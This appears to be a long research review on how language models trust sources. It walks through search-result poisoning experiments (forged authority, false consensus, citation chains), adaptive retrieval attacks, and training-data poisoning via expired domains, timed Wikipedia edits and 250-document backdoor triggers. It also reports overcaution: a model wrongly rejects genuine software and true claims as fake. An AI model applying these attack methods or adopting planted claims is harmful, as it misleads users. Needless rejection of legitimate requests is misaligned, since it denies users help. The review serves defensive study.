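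Models should also take a claim's content into account when deciding how much to trust it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested this by giving six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source reported a statistically impossible margin of error, 50 to 60 times narrower than its sample could support. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they caught the flaw at least 95% of the time, though they usually missed a subtler one in another test. When they had to weigh all four sources, impossible statistics still added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

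In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the range seemed "unrealistically precise" but still gave the source significant weight. An adversary who uses the right report format may therefore get a model to trust bad numbers, even when the model can recognise the problem.

Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. More specific instructions often reduced the influence of valid statistics as well as impossible ones, which Pradhan and Goley describe as blanket scepticism. Claude Opus 4.5 was somewhat more selective than that. A checklist naming the exact flaws cut the influence of impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28 and that of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the dissenting one. But a real reader seldom knows in advance which flaws to look for.

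Warning labels can also make a model more hesitant without making it more accurate. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to find the colour code of an imaginary item and planted a code in a retrieved record. The model adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials. Marking the record "unchecked" and adding other details barely changed that figure (15 of 24), but reduced the number of correct codes the model accepted from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12.

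The model did much better in a separate run, where Bronder gave it a tool that looked up the right answer. It used the tool every time and adopted none of the 96 false codes. This was one small experiment on one artificial task, and the tool was always right.

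## The SearchGEO experiment: forged authority and false consensus

Chen and colleagues placed fake pages among real search results in a test they called SearchGEO, whereas most of the experiments above gave models short, artificial prompts. They gave 13 models a search tool and asked for recommendations, such as which supplements help with type 2 diabetes. Some of the results promoted an invented product or service, and the researchers counted how often the models recommended it.

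### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each, they prepared a reference answer and a false claim for the attacker to promote. One false claim, about diabetes, was that a made-up supplement called GlucoBalance Pro was clinically proven.

SearchGEO saved Google's top ten results for each question and replaced either one or three of them with fakes, which were never put on the public web. The models could search again, and searches on other subjects returned live Google results with no fakes.

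Each model answered every question once with unaltered results and once under each of six attacks, which gave 264 attacked answers per model. In the 572 answers with unaltered results, no model recommended an invented product, so the recommendations under attack must have come from the fakes.

An answer counted as a success for the attacker if it presented the product as a legitimate choice, even if it also advised seeing a doctor first. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers, but it had also written the fakes and was one of the 13 models tested. As a check, Claude Opus 4.7 re-judged a sample of GPT-5.4-mini's own answers and agreed with its verdicts every time. But GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented product only twice in the main test, so the sample can't have included many successful attacks. The check also provides little evidence of how fairly GPT-5.4-mini judged the other 12 models.

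The test's main assumption is that the fakes have already reached the search results. Its success rates therefore give only the second of two probabilities:

chance of misleading a user = chance that the fakes reach the results × chance that the model then recommends the product

If an adversary got three fakes into the results 5% of the time, and they misled the model 73% of the time, the attack would mislead about 4% of users. Nobody knows how often an adversary could get three fakes into the results for ordinary product questions. Guerra and colleagues' test of data voids doesn't help much in estimating this, because their planted pages had no competition.

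### Which attacks worked

Two of the attacks hid either commands or statements in a page's code. Another put the false claim in the search engine's short summary of a page, but not on the page itself. Forged authority used a single page that seemed to come from an institution or expert. False consensus used three pages of different kinds that made the same claim without mentioning one another. In the citation chain, a review cited an apparent authority, and a forum post cited both.

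| Attack | Fake results | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands | 1 | 0.3% |
| Hidden statements | 1 | 2.4% |
| Misleading summary | 1 | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | 1 | 14.2% |
| False consensus | 3 | 24.8% |
| Authority with a citation chain | 3 | 37.2% |

The first three attacks rarely worked. The models resisted tricks with a page's code much better than ordinary-looking pages that made false claims.

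The citation chain did at least as well as the false consensus on all ten models not made by Google. It should have been less convincing, because its three pages openly depend on one another, and a careful reader would trace them back to the first and count them as one source. Those models apparently treated the citations as extra support and did not account for the pages' shared origin.

The success rate also varied by subject, averaging 22% for technology, 19% for law, 7% for health and 5% for finance across all six attacks. Developers may have trained models to be more careful about medicine and money. An unfamiliar password manager may also be more believable than an unfamiliar fund with guaranteed returns.

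The invented brands may make the test too easy for the models in one respect. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already find plausible, and the models tested here had no reason to find GlucoBalance Pro plausible before they searched.

### From 0% to 31%

The models differed more than the attacks' averages suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended an invented product. These are the success rates against seven of the other 12 models:

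| Model | All six attacks | Forged authority | False consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

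Each attack covered only 44 questions, so a rate of 2.3% means a single answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fooled in none of its 264 answers, but its true rate could still be about 1% if the answers were independent. It could be higher because the same 44 questions recur under every attack.

The most resistant models seem to have succeeded in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often detected signs of coordination among the fakes and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini searched little, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied mainly on knowledge from its training. That would protect it against an invented product but could make it miss a real new one. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most, almost five times per question, but still failed more often than either, so extra searching alone is not enough to protect a model.

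Each company's cheaper models generally did worse than its more expensive ones. Chen and colleagues worry that people who pay less also get less protection, without being told. Price isn't a reliable guide across companies, though, since GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, did far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Three sources or three copies

The researchers varied the number of fake sources on Gemini 3 Flash to test whether it mattered. False consensus succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. The citation chain also became more effective with each added source. Repeating one forged authority two or three times made almost no difference.

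The position of the fakes had no clear effect either. With three fakes, false consensus succeeded 77% of the time when they were at the top of the list, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. A test this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

The result for repeated sources seems to conflict with the one from Schuster and colleagues, whose 13 smaller models favoured a claim once it appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. One possible explanation is that stronger models have learned to discount copies. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested this by asking four models whether 80 false claims about invented people were true. The models saw each claim in one report or in three, and accepted it at these rates:

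| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Phi-4 14B | 21% | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, behaved much as Gemini 3 Flash did in SearchGEO. Identical copies did not significantly change its answers, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. Copies from different outlets swayed the two smaller models far more, though ten copies swayed them less than three did.

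Differences between models can't fully explain the different results, because both repetition studies tested Llama 3.2 3B. It favoured a claim repeated by one user in the first study, but accepted none of the claims repeated by one outlet in the second. The tasks also differed, as Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two conflicting records with no chance to reason, while Metales and colleagues asked about one claim at a time. In SearchGEO, the models wrote full answers and had at least seven real results to draw on.

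That competing evidence may also have mattered. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models web text that contradicted their first answers to yes-or-no questions, without naming any sources. Rewordings of one document changed 70% to 77% of the answers, while different documents changed 63% to 68%. But for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest open model in the test, different documents worked better than rewordings when the model saw only one or two documents. Rewordings were also less effective when that model had already seen evidence for both sides. SearchGEO had few fakes and many real results, so repetition was perhaps unlikely to have much effect there.

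SearchGEO can't show which difference between its fake pages mattered, because the outlet, wording and page type all changed together. The distinction may not matter much for users. One adversary controlled all three pages, so the second and third added no more evidence than exact copies would have, but a filter that deleted duplicates would have left all three in place.

### Answers that moved part of the way

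A failed attack could still change the answer, for example by getting the product a neutral mention or pushing out some of the standard advice. The judge scored each answer from 0, for agreement with the reference answer, to 1, for complete adoption of the attacker's claim. The researchers compared the score with the same model's score on unaltered results.

Some failed attacks still moved the answer by at least 0.3. This happened in 15.0% of failed citation-chain attacks, 9.6% of failed forged-authority attacks and 8.8% of failed false-consensus attacks. The rate was under 3% for hidden text and misleading summaries, and much of that is probably ordinary variation, because those attacks moved the average answer slightly away from the attacker's claim. Counting every partial shift as a success would raise the overall success rate from 13.4% to 18.7%.

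Models were poor at detecting the damage in their own answers. On the technology questions, GPT-5.4-mini rated the credibility of answers without being told which were under attack. It gave answers that recommended an invented product an average of 0.30 out of 1, while the models that had written them gave them 0.61. A model asked to review its own answer would therefore miss many of these errors.

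### Prompts that help some models

Chen and colleagues tried a defensive prompt based on advice from OWASP, a software security non-profit. It instructed models to examine their sources, treat web content as possibly hostile and find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. They also tested the models in the default setup of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to see how they would behave in a real product.

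| Model | No defence | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models, but false consensus still fooled Gemini 3 Flash 54.5% of the time and the citation chain fooled it 68.2% of the time. The advice to look for two or three independent sources is weak here because three fake sources that don't mention one another appear to satisfy it.

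OpenClaw's setup helped two models but made Gemini 3 Flash worse. Forged authority succeeded on that model 59.1% of the time, up from 27.3%, and the researchers did not identify which part of the setup was responsible. A company that tests only the model, without the setup it will run in, may therefore misjudge how safe the finished product is.

Newer models can follow such an instruction perfectly and still do worse. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and asked for the probability that a statement was true. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt included the odds that reports from the same source would share an error, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer exactly.

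In one version, reports from the same source made their errors independently, so all six were useful. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities until the researchers told them to count each source only once. Both followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers were typically about 21 percentage points off. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases and improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. It is useful only if the extra reports add nothing and the model would otherwise overcount them.

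Having several AI agents vote may not help either if they all read the same pages. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents using majority voting accepted a rumour more than half the time, forming a false consensus of their own. Adding a judge with access to the original material did not bring the rate below half.

### The cost of suspicion

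The main test rewarded models for refusing unfamiliar products, because every unfamiliar product the attackers promoted was fake. To test real software, Chen and colleagues asked about skills, add-ons that let an AI agent do a new job such as booking travel. A bad recommendation here is more dangerous because the answer can include a command that installs the add-on.

The researchers first asked the models ten questions about skills for OpenClaw, with unaltered search results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most robust model in the main test, gave no useful answer to any of them. In eight cases it rejected OpenClaw itself, or a genuine way to add skills to it, as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time.

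Under a false-consensus attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the invented skill in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it and supplied the installation command every time. GPT-5.4-mini had looked nearly immune in the main test. It may have done worse here because it could name established password managers but no established skill to recommend instead. GPT-5.5, which was not in the main test, also accepted the invented skill in all ten cases.

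Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no false rejections in three questions about Hermes Agent, a similar product, or in eight about other developer tools. It also stopped rejecting OpenClaw in four versions of the questions where the skill would only read information, such as flight prices, but it still usually failed to give a useful answer. These samples are too small to show how often users would meet the problem, but they do show that a 0% success rate for attackers can come with false rejections and unhelpful answers.

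Metales and colleagues found a more severe case of this problem. When they added a note saying that three reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting any of the false claims about invented people, but it also stopped accepting the true ones. It had accepted most claims that came in a single report without a note. It seems to have treated the note as a reason to disbelieve the story, when the note only meant that the three reports should count as one.

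### Attacks that adapt

SearchGEO's fakes stayed the same whatever the models did. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested attacks that change in response to a model's defences. Five models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1, had to answer 300 questions that each required several linked facts. The models searched a closed collection of about 197 million web pages, and the researchers inserted forged pages into the results. Over three rounds, software revised the attacks while the models received updated warnings about them.

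An attack could succeed in two ways. The model could accept the forged page as evidence, or it could find a contradiction it was unable to resolve and give up. The researchers compared the adaptive attack with two fixed ones, one that changed key facts in real pages and one that forged a page to suit each question. Averaged over the five models and three sets of questions, their results were:

| Attack | Accepted forged evidence | Gave up | Total |
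|---|---|---|---|
| Changed facts, before warning | 9% | 12% | 21% |
| Changed facts, after warning | 8% | 10% | 18% |
| Fixed forgery, before warning | 51% | 5% | 56% |
| Fixed forgery, after warning | 24% | 14% | 38% |
| Adaptive, first round, before warning | 27% | 48% | 75% |
| Adaptive, third round, after warning | 17% | 48% | 65% |

Without any attack, the models answered 82% of the questions correctly. Under the adaptive attack, they gave a correct answer free of the attack's influence only 29% of the time in the third round, after the updated warning.

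But the adaptive version's higher total comes entirely from models that didn't answer. The fixed forgery led models to accept false evidence more often, both before and after a warning. An adversary who wants chatbots to repeat a falsehood would have gained nothing from the adaptive version. It would better suit someone who wants to stop users from getting a true answer, which also happens when a model treats too much of the evidence as suspect to answer.

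Filters that looked for suspicious keywords or statistically unusual text barely helped, because the forged pages read like normal writing. RobustRAG, a method that gets a separate answer from each page and then combines the answers, helped somewhat. Warning the model about the attacks worked best, but its effect varied by model. On one set of questions in the first round, a warning cut the attacks' total success rate from 69% to 16% for GLM-5.1, but only from 71% to 60% for Qwen-Turbo. The warnings described the exact attacks being used, which a real defender would seldom know in such detail.

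Wang and colleagues also used a language model as judge, but checked it more thoroughly than the SearchGEO team did. Two people and two other models each labelled 100 of the records it had judged, split evenly among the possible outcomes, and agreed with the judge on 96 or 97. Where they disagreed, the judge had underestimated the attack.

The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them easier to mislead, though it is unclear by how much. In Naphade's experiment, asking models to reason about the documents changed the average probability of a "yes" by less than one percentage point.

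## Source reputation in training data

The models in SearchGEO read the fake pages while answering a question. A source's reputation can also matter months or years earlier, when a developer chooses pretraining text.

The selection of training data begins with the crawler. Common Crawl copies only part of the web, starting from a list of addresses that volunteers compiled in 2008, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, 2026) points out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. Developers then filter the pages it did fetch, and reputation has influenced those filters in several ways.

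### From Reddit votes to quality scores

To train GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI collected pages that people had linked to on Reddit, a discussion site whose users vote posts up or down. A page qualified if the post had at least three upvotes, which are easy to fake. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined a public reconstruction of the collection. The BBC and *The Guardian* were the largest sources, with 1.5% of the documents each, and 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the text. The votes had mostly favoured established publishers. The ninth-largest source was the *Daily Mail*, which the English Wikipedia has deprecated.

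To filter Common Crawl for GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell books, Wikipedia articles and Reddit-linked pages from ordinary crawled pages. The filter selected pages that read like reputable sources, regardless of where they came from. For its first LLaMA model, in 2023, Meta similarly trained a classifier to tell pages that Wikipedia's editors had cited as references from random pages, and discarded the Common Crawl pages that didn't resemble references.

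Some of the best-documented open datasets have since moved further away from reputation. *Olmo 3* followed an earlier dataset, DCLM, in using chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five" as its classifier's examples of good text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that DCLM's developers chose the forum's top-voted answers and used neither Wikipedia nor books. Reddit votes still play a part, but they reward clear explanations regardless of who wrote them. The classifier scores a page on its wording, not its address. Pages that read like a helpful chatbot's answer probably score well, which would favor the AI-written filler on Dougan's fake local newspapers.

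*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines "quality" narrowly, as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining. That prediction is only a proxy for a model's scores on standard tests. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), filters that use such classifiers improve those scores, but much of the benefit comes from removing bad text, not from the remaining text being closer to the good examples.

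Developers with enough computing power may not need to filter their training data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that unfiltered text went from the worst training set to the best as computing power increased. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they repeated falsehoods.

### Reliable and unreliable news score alike

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether a quality filter can recognise accurate reporting. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085).

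A result like that can mean that a study was too small to detect a difference, but this one was large. If the test used all the articles, the p-value implies that the filter would have passed both groups at practically the same rate, within about two percentage points, whatever cut-off score a developer chose.

Subject and style did affect the score. Among opinion pieces in American high-school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and elections scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by five. A fake newspaper full of long, impersonal articles about politics would benefit from all three effects.

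The newer filters were trained on different examples, so they may behave differently, but at least one also responds to style. The FineWeb-Edu filter selects educational pages from FineWeb, a large open collection of text from Common Crawl. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that reformatting documents to look like Wikipedia articles would reverse the filter's decision on about 7% of them, admitting text it would otherwise exclude.

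### How a model can learn to trust a source

In ordinary pretraining, nobody tells the model which documents to believe. It might still learn that some sources are dependable if relying on them helps it predict other text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by further training Pythia, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model.

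They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with random aliases, such as "xyz". They then wrote short definitions stating who each alias was, and began each with one of two tags. The tags were random strings of letters, so the model could not have learned anything about them before.

In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag were always right and definitions with the other were always wrong. The model could discover this only by combining the definitions with separate documents that contained questions and answers about the aliases. In the second stage, it saw definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but no questions or answers about them. A small example shows the pattern:

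| Stage | Tag | Definition | What the question-and-answer documents show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | xyz was a queen |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | abc lived in the UK |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | Nothing |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | Nothing |

In the first stage, treating xyz as Cleopatra helps the model predict the word "queen", while treating abc as Socrates leads it to wrongly predict ancient Greece. In the second stage, nothing confirms or contradicts either definition. A model that learned equally from all its training text would then be as likely to call qwe a scientist as to call bgn one.

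The model learned more from the definitions with the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions with different aliases and tags. The tag's record in the first stage had changed how much the model learned from new statements in the second.

The researchers also tried tags that were right or wrong only most of the time. When the reliable tag was right about 95% of the aliases, the model sometimes absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than right definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the question-and-answer documents contradicted the wrong definitions. By analogy, a model might accept one false story from an outlet that had been right 19 times out of 20, which would benefit an adversary who captured a respected newspaper.

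That analogy goes well beyond the evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call their datasets toys and cannot conclusively explain the effect. They also could not explain why the model, when asked directly who an alias was, did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. But the effect also appeared in other models, including a version of Llama 2, and it grew with model size among the Pythia models. It became noticeable at one billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's chatbots have.

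### Training with web addresses attached

Real web pages have addresses but no reliability tags. Developers normally leave the addresses out of the training text, but two groups of researchers have tested the effect of including them.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people mixed with seven times as much junk text. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20. Putting the same marker at the start of every biography, like putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the loss to a factor of two, even though nothing in the training identified the marker as a sign of useful text.

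The biographies in this experiment were useful because their facts were repeated often, which made them worth storing, not because the facts were true. Facts in the junk were seldom repeated. A model that learned to favour text for its repetition might also favour a propaganda site that kept repeating the same claims.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web text. They put each page's domain name in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left the names out for the last 10%, so that the finished model could work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on standard tests as one trained on 50% more text without domain names.

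The researchers could also use the addresses to steer the finished model. Putting the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, before the questions in a test of common sense raised the model's score from 54.7% to 60.9%. The address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Made-up addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, also raised the average score over ten tests, but by only half a percentage point. The model had never seen a page from that site, so it was presumably responding to the words in the name. A well-chosen name might give an invented newspaper a similar advantage.

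Training went faster because the addresses showed which pages came from the same place, not because some of the names were famous. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the average test score stayed the same. This fits the tag experiment, in which random strings acquired a reputation from the text that followed them.

Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once, and they measured test scores and offensive language, not whether models treated false claims as true. Later work has found limits to the method. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), only detailed labels sped up training, while broad categories made no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that a model trained this way was worse at inferring the kind of text from a short passage. Developers of commercial models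 seldom describe their training in enough detail to show whether they attach addresses.

### Taking over a good record

LLaMA's filter compared a page's text with the text of pages that Wikipedia cited. It did not check whether Wikipedia cited the page itself. If an adversary had won a Wikipedia citation to get a page into the training data, the classifier would have had one more example to learn from, but the page would not have been admitted automatically. The Pravda network's links on Wikipedia therefore don't show that its articles would have passed the filter. Imitating the style of cited pages would probably have worked better than winning citations. These are inferences from how the filter worked, not measured results.

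In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured a weakness in large datasets of captioned images whose publishers distribute only the captions and the images' web addresses. Users have to download the images themselves, perhaps years after they were chosen. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. The buyer takes over the previous owner's place in the dataset, much as the operators of Indian Chronicles took over dead organisations' places at the United Nations.

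Carlini and colleagues estimated that someone could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections, for $60 a year. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its publishers had taken nearly a year to assemble it, and some domains had already lapsed.

Replacing much less than 0.01% of a dataset can be enough to make a model mislabel a chosen picture. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model gave the chosen picture their intended wrong label 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains and counted more than 800 downloads they could have tampered with. They served no images from those domains and found no sign that anyone else had carried out the attack.

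The publisher can remedy this by including a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does. Downloading software can then reject any image that doesn't match its hash. Six of the datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers, and the researchers built the check into the most popular downloading tool. Three datasets released after the paper's first version still lacked hashes.

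The check can also reject harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would have thrown away the other 1.8 million, though most were probably harmless, since websites often resize or recompress their pictures.

Collections such as FineWeb distribute the text itself, so a later owner of a domain can't alter copies that people already have. That owner could still publish new pages for the next crawl, at an address with a good reputation. The address probably wouldn't help much, because the quality classifiers don't use it. It might matter more if a developer trained a model on pages with their addresses attached.

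#### Edits that outlive their correction

The second weakness concerns Wikipedia. Developers usually train on complete copies of the site that the Wikimedia Foundation makes at regular intervals. Volunteers remove most vandalism within minutes or hours, but a copy made before they do so keeps the bad edit permanently. The foundation made these copies on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could have timed an edit to appear just before one.

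Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits just before Wikipedia's periodic snapshots could have put bad text into the saved copies of 6.5% of English articles. They based this on the public record of past edits and corrections and made no edits themselves. Many smaller editions were more exposed, and the highest estimate for any language was 25.3%. The researchers expected blocked accounts and limits on editing to keep a real attacker below these figures.

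The paper proposed copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors had reversed about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the share of bad edits that survived from 50% to 10%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem. The paper reports that several image datasets had adopted the remedy it proposed for them, but it reports no equivalent change at Wikipedia.

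A model does not necessarily learn a sentence that appears in its training text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models needed about 1,000 exposures to a fact to store knowledge at full efficiency, and with 100 exposures they stored about half as much. A well-timed edit puts one sentence into one copy of Wikipedia, whereas the administrators who took control of the Croatian Wikipedia could keep their version in every copy for years, which gave other websites time to repeat it.

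### What 250 documents can do

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that 250 planted documents were enough to attack models of every size tested. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of a model's training text, which would make large models hard to attack. In the study, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

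The number of planted documents also mattered more than their share of the training data in a second test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the trigger's effect.

The trigger in the experiment is a phrase that ordinary documents don't use, so the model learns no other response to it from the rest of its training text. A model trained on a false claim about the war in Ukraine would also see everything else that people have written about the war, and the number of articles needed may well grow with the amount of competing text. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 articles could make a model believe a false story. The closest parallel is a claim in a data void, but the experiment didn't test that either.

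The researchers also put their documents directly into the training data, whereas an adversary would have to get them past the filters. A quality filter would probably have caught these documents, because each ended in a long run of random text. A fluent false article would be harder to catch, judging by how GPT-3's rebuilt filter scored unreliable news.

### State media in training text

The experiments with tags and triggers show what can happen in a laboratory, but researchers have also measured what real training datasets contain. The best evidence is about state media, meaning outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence.

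In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual companion. They divided the outlets into independent ones, such as the BBC, and those whose governments control what they publish. State media made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, but the controlled outlets' share of those state-media pages had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%.

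Most of the change came in late 2016, when the controlled outlets more than doubled their pages, and in late 2024, when the independent outlets' pages fell to a fraction of what they had been. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to publishers blocking crawlers. As described earlier, reputable news sites are also much more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers. Both findings suggest that careful publishers are leaving the training data faster than others.

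The 93% depends partly on how the researchers labelled the outlets. They applied the 2025 labels to every year, although Voice of America and its sister stations moved from the independent group to the controlled one only in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

State media matters most in languages with little other text online. It supplied 17.8% of pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. A high share doesn't necessarily mean propaganda, since the figure for Norwegian Nynorsk was 7.7%, all from independent broadcasters. In Uyghur, controlled outlets accounted for 58.5% of the state-media pages, or about 10% of all pages in the language. The controlled outlets include the American-funded Radio Free Asia, so not all of that 10% comes from the Chinese government.

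For Chinese, Li and colleagues found just 0.2%, because so much other text dilutes it, but they counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for the text itself instead in *State media control influences large language models*, the *Nature* study mentioned earlier that compared chatbots' answers in Chinese and English. They took more than 700,000 articles that the Chinese government had either scripted for newspapers or approved for an official app, and looked for long passages from them in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection.

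They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from the Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. Those documents made up about 0.2% of the total, the same as the other study's figure, although the two studies used different collections and definitions. A filter that blocked those websites would have missed nearly nine-tenths of the material, because it had already spread to other sites and lost its link to the government before any model was trained on it.

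#### Whether the text changes the answers

Waight and colleagues gave several commercial models the first halves of phrases typical of state media to test whether the models had been trained on such material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, which suggests that they had.

The researchers then trained an open model, Llama 2, on extra Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web pages also made its answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

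This experiment comes closer than the trigger study to changing the factual claims in a model's output, but its conditions made an effect easier to produce. Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, and the scripted articles were concentrated in one stage between its original pretraining and a final round of standard training in English. In a real collection, they would be mixed with about 60 times as many other documents.

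For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China without knowing which language each question was asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. In a similar test in the languages of 37 other countries, models' answers in a country's own language tended to be more favourable to its government where the press was less free.

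People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, regardless of government scripts. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results have other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains the combined results. They also report that the memory test and both language comparisons gave the same results with the newest models available at publication.

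The researchers believe that this influence has so far been unintentional. The Chinese government wrote the articles for human readers, and publishing a great deal of text that was free to copy was enough to get them into training data, without faking a reputation. Whether governments will now seek this influence on purpose is conjecture, although the Pravda network suggests that someone may already be trying.

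At least one developer deliberately filters such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers screen Russian text for state propaganda. They also filter it by topic, because Russian law punishes people who contradict the government on subjects such as gay rights. Even private citizens with no link to the state publish mostly one side of those subjects, and removing state outlets from the training text would not restore what other people were afraid to publish.

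## Ratings and exclusion lists as a defence

A company whose chatbot searches the web can drop untrustworthy sites from the results before the model reads them. Rating bodies have compiled lists of such sites for years, mostly for advertisers, and the European Union has banned some Russian outlets.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) is a not-for-profit company in London that researches how harmful content makes money online. In October 2026 it published a test of two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on claims found mainly on Kremlin-aligned sites. It also tried an exclusion list on Claude. The list removed almost all the hostile sites from Claude's search results but made no clear difference to how often the answers agreed with the claims.

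### The supposed capture of Volnoye

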